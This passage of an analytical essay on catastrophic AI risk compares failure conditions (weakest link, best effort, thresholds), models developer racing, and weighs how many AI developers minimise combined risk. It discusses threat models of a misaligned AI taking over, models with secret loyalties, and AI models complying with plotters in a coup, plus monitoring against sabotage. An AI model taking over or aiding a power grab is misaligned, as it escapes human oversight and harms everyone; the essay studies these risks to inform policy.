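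Much of this typology agrees with the table. The bioweapon scenario is Type-1 if the later barriers are weak. A government that uses AI to overpower its rivals fits Type-2a. Economic displacement and the loss of influence over institutions fit Type-2b. Bostrom's example of Type-2b is a threshold condition, in which an action saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity, so even a very high threshold offers little safety when everyone has the same incentive.

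Type-1 includes inventions with which one person could end civilisation, but also inventions that would take a separate attacker in each of several hundred cities, so it is not equivalent to the any-failure condition. Bostrom uses this range to estimate how much the risk would fall if the number of people who want mass destruction halved. If one attacker is enough, halving a group of thousands hardly helps. If the number required could be anywhere within four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the group lowers the risk by about log₁₀(2)/4, or 7.5 percentage points. This is close to Bostrom's figure of a 5% or 10% reduction.

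The typology can also assign the same failure to two different types. If one misaligned system takes over because every developer misjudged the danger, the disaster is Type-0. If the developers knew the danger but released the system because they feared losing a race, it is Type-2a. One failure is enough in both cases. The distinction is still useful because better testing might prevent the misjudgment, while stopping the race requires an agreement that competitors can trust.

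Bostrom classifies dangers by who would cause them and why, so none of his types is based on safeguards. One invention could therefore have a single safeguard against it while another of the same type has six.

### Weakest links and best efforts

Economists sort these problems differently, by how people's separate contributions combine. In Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the amount of a public good that everyone receives may be the smallest contribution, the largest or the sum of them all. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these cases with a city's defences. An attacker may get in at the lowest point of one wall or have to climb the highest of several walls, or the wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort.

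This translates directly into failures. Let xᵢ be the protection that unit i provides and h the amount needed to prevent a disaster:

- With a weakest link, disaster happens if min(xᵢ) < h, so one unit below h is enough.
- With a best effort, it happens if max(xᵢ) < h, so every unit has to fall short.
- With total effort, it happens if Σxᵢ < h, which is a kind of threshold.

Varian shows that when people differ in how hard they find safety work, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. This is because a total-effort system benefits from the person who finds the work easiest, while a weakest-link system depends on whoever finds it hardest.

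Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can leave the work to others. That is mildly encouraging for any-failure scenarios, but we can infer little from it about a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), an experiment on shared goals, found that uncertainty about how much was needed was especially harmful in weakest-link groups, where others couldn't make up for one low contributor. AI developers face the same uncertainty about how much safety is enough.

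The scheme can mislead when a problem has several parts. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied economist Scott Barrett's version of it to AI and classed the technical work of making advanced AI safe as a single best effort, meaning that one team could solve it for everyone, as with deflecting an asteroid. That may be true of the research, but a safety method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it, so adoption is a weakest-link problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

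Barrett's version also has a category for mutual restraint, where countries provide the public good by not doing something, such as building nuclear weapons. AI Impacts uses this category for the danger that one country captures the benefits of advanced AI. If one breach were enough to cause the harm, this scenario would need only one failure, much like a weakest link. Barrett's distinction is still useful, because a country that lacks the money for safety may need help, while one that sees an advantage in breaking an agreement needs a reason not to.

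Adding up contributions describes the cascading scenario poorly, because one system's failure can overload the others. It works better for economic displacement, where the jobs each employer cuts count towards a total, though even there one firm's layoffs can reduce another's sales.

### Different protections for different conditions

When any single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the most useful measures are to set a minimum standard for everyone and to reduce the number of places where a failure can happen. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, recommends basic safety and monitoring capabilities wherever AI is developed or deployed. It also warns that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, so a standard with gaps could change only where the failure happens.

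Making companies pay for the damage isn't always enough to prevent failures. In Varian's weakest-link model, if whoever is liable pays the others' full losses, the others have no reason to be careful, and one careless participant is enough to make the system fail. He shows that a legal standard of care works better, because participants are liable only if they fall below it. If a catastrophe would leave no court to sue in, somebody would have to enforce the standard beforehand.

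When a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, developers need safeguards that work in different ways. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, halving the failure rate of any one halves the total risk, so developers can work on whichever is easiest to improve. In a weakest-link scenario, by contrast, work on any unit other than the weakest is largely wasted.

If regulators make every developer use the same monitoring method, they raise the minimum quality of monitoring but also give every monitor the same blind spots. It would be better to require a result, such as catching a certain share of attempted sabotage in tests, and let developers reach it in different ways.

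When a scenario needs failures to reach a threshold, the margin to watch is how many more failures society could absorb. Average failure rates can stay level while this margin shrinks. A government could track what share of its army would obey a court if the leader defied it, or how many hospitals could work through a week without their AI suppliers. The margin that triggers a warning should be larger where failures spread quickly.

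### Fewer developers or more

These remedies conflict over how many companies should build the most advanced AI. Having fewer developers reduces the chance that one of them fails, but it also leaves fewer independent organisations that could expose a plot or refuse to help with it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how competition affects developers' speed. Each company gains from finishing earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With N companies, each accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

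Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the market prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. For three companies this comes to 8.3% a month. A common rule that binds all of them would accept the delay for 0.25%.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model |
|---|---|
| Two, racing | 53% |
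| Three, racing | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 81% |
| Any of these numbers, under a common rule | 6% |

The risk rises between two companies and five only because the companies race faster. Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed, so the model leaves out the extra chances to fail that come with more companies, which would add to the danger. The percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario and fits the model to it, and the common rule lowers the risk to 6% by stretching 18 months of development to 69. If the rule could add at most a year, the risk would be 47%.

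In the model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. A voluntary promise would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. Non-binding pledges helped weakest-link groups in the experiment in *All It Takes Is One*, but its participants weren't competing for a market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

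In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race. Safety requirements could still help. In the model, requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% would cut the risk from racing from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would race faster in response.

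Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing would be dangerous in the bioweapon scenario, where every published capability could give attackers another model to use. Gan points out that the findings would also reach foreign rivals.

Merging the companies would end the race between them, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that this is probably a bad idea. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a bigger target and might lead China to speed up its own AI development. There would also be no competitors with the skill and motive to find a secret loyalty in the project's models. Forethought doubts that internal checks could replace competitors, because a project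 with enormous power could abandon them.

A simple calculation shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose each developer's AI has an independent 2% chance of taking over. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a group tries to seize power, and that each developer's model has a 50% chance of complying with them. The last two columns show the combined risk, first if the plotters need every developer's model and then if they need only one.

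| Developers | AI takeover | Total risk if plotters need every model | Total risk if one model is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.088 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.117 | 0.29 |

If the plotters need every model, three developers is the safest number. Halving each developer's takeover risk to 1% raises the safest number to four and lowers the total risk to about 5%, so a good minimum standard makes it safer to have more developers. But if one compliant model is enough for a coup, each new developer raises the risk of both a takeover and a coup. The number of companies may therefore matter less than whether any one of them could give plotters everything they need.

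Putting several companies under one enforced rule might slow the race while still letting the companies watch one another. They would have a commercial reason to do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. But whoever enforces the rule gains power over all the companies, and would need outside checks too.

### The risk from all the scenarios together

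Humanity has to avoid every one of these catastrophes, however many failures each one needs. Critch and Tsimerman make this explicit for scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these scenarios by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, a smaller group of individuals or the AI itself. The resulting five categories cover every possible case, so survival requires preventing all five. The total risk therefore has an any-failure condition, in which failing to prevent one scenario is enough for catastrophe.

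If each of the five categories independently had a 4% chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Eliminating one category would lower the total only to 15%, while halving the chance of each would lower it to 10%. A measure that partly reduces every risk can therefore lower the total more than one that eliminates a single risk. Slowing a race between developers might be such a measure if haste makes several kinds of disaster more likely.

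*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that technical work on alignment may not be enough. Even if every leading developer adopted a working solution, people could still misuse obedient AI, and slower damage could accumulate. The paper adds that surviving a danger once doesn't remove it, because the same kind of failure can happen later with more powerful systems.

Solving one problem can also make another worse. Bostrom describes how a state might stop Type-1 attacks by making everyone wear a device that films them continuously. He calculates that, at about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. If this surveillance cut the risk from individuals from 4% to 1%, but doubled the risk from states to 8% because nobody could organise against a murderous government, the total risk would rise slightly, from 18.5% to 19.4%.

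Applying the same formula to the eight scenarios in the table would be wrong because they overlap and one can lead to another. For example, a cascading breakdown can leave society too weak to resist a takeover. Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by assigning each event to the first category that fits. But their categories cover only killing, so a world in which people survive without any influence would have to be added separately.

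Expert surveys have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continued as usual. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. To estimate the total risk, the experts would also have to say how often the same events would cause several of these outcomes. The study's definition of catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far below the scale of the disasters in the table.
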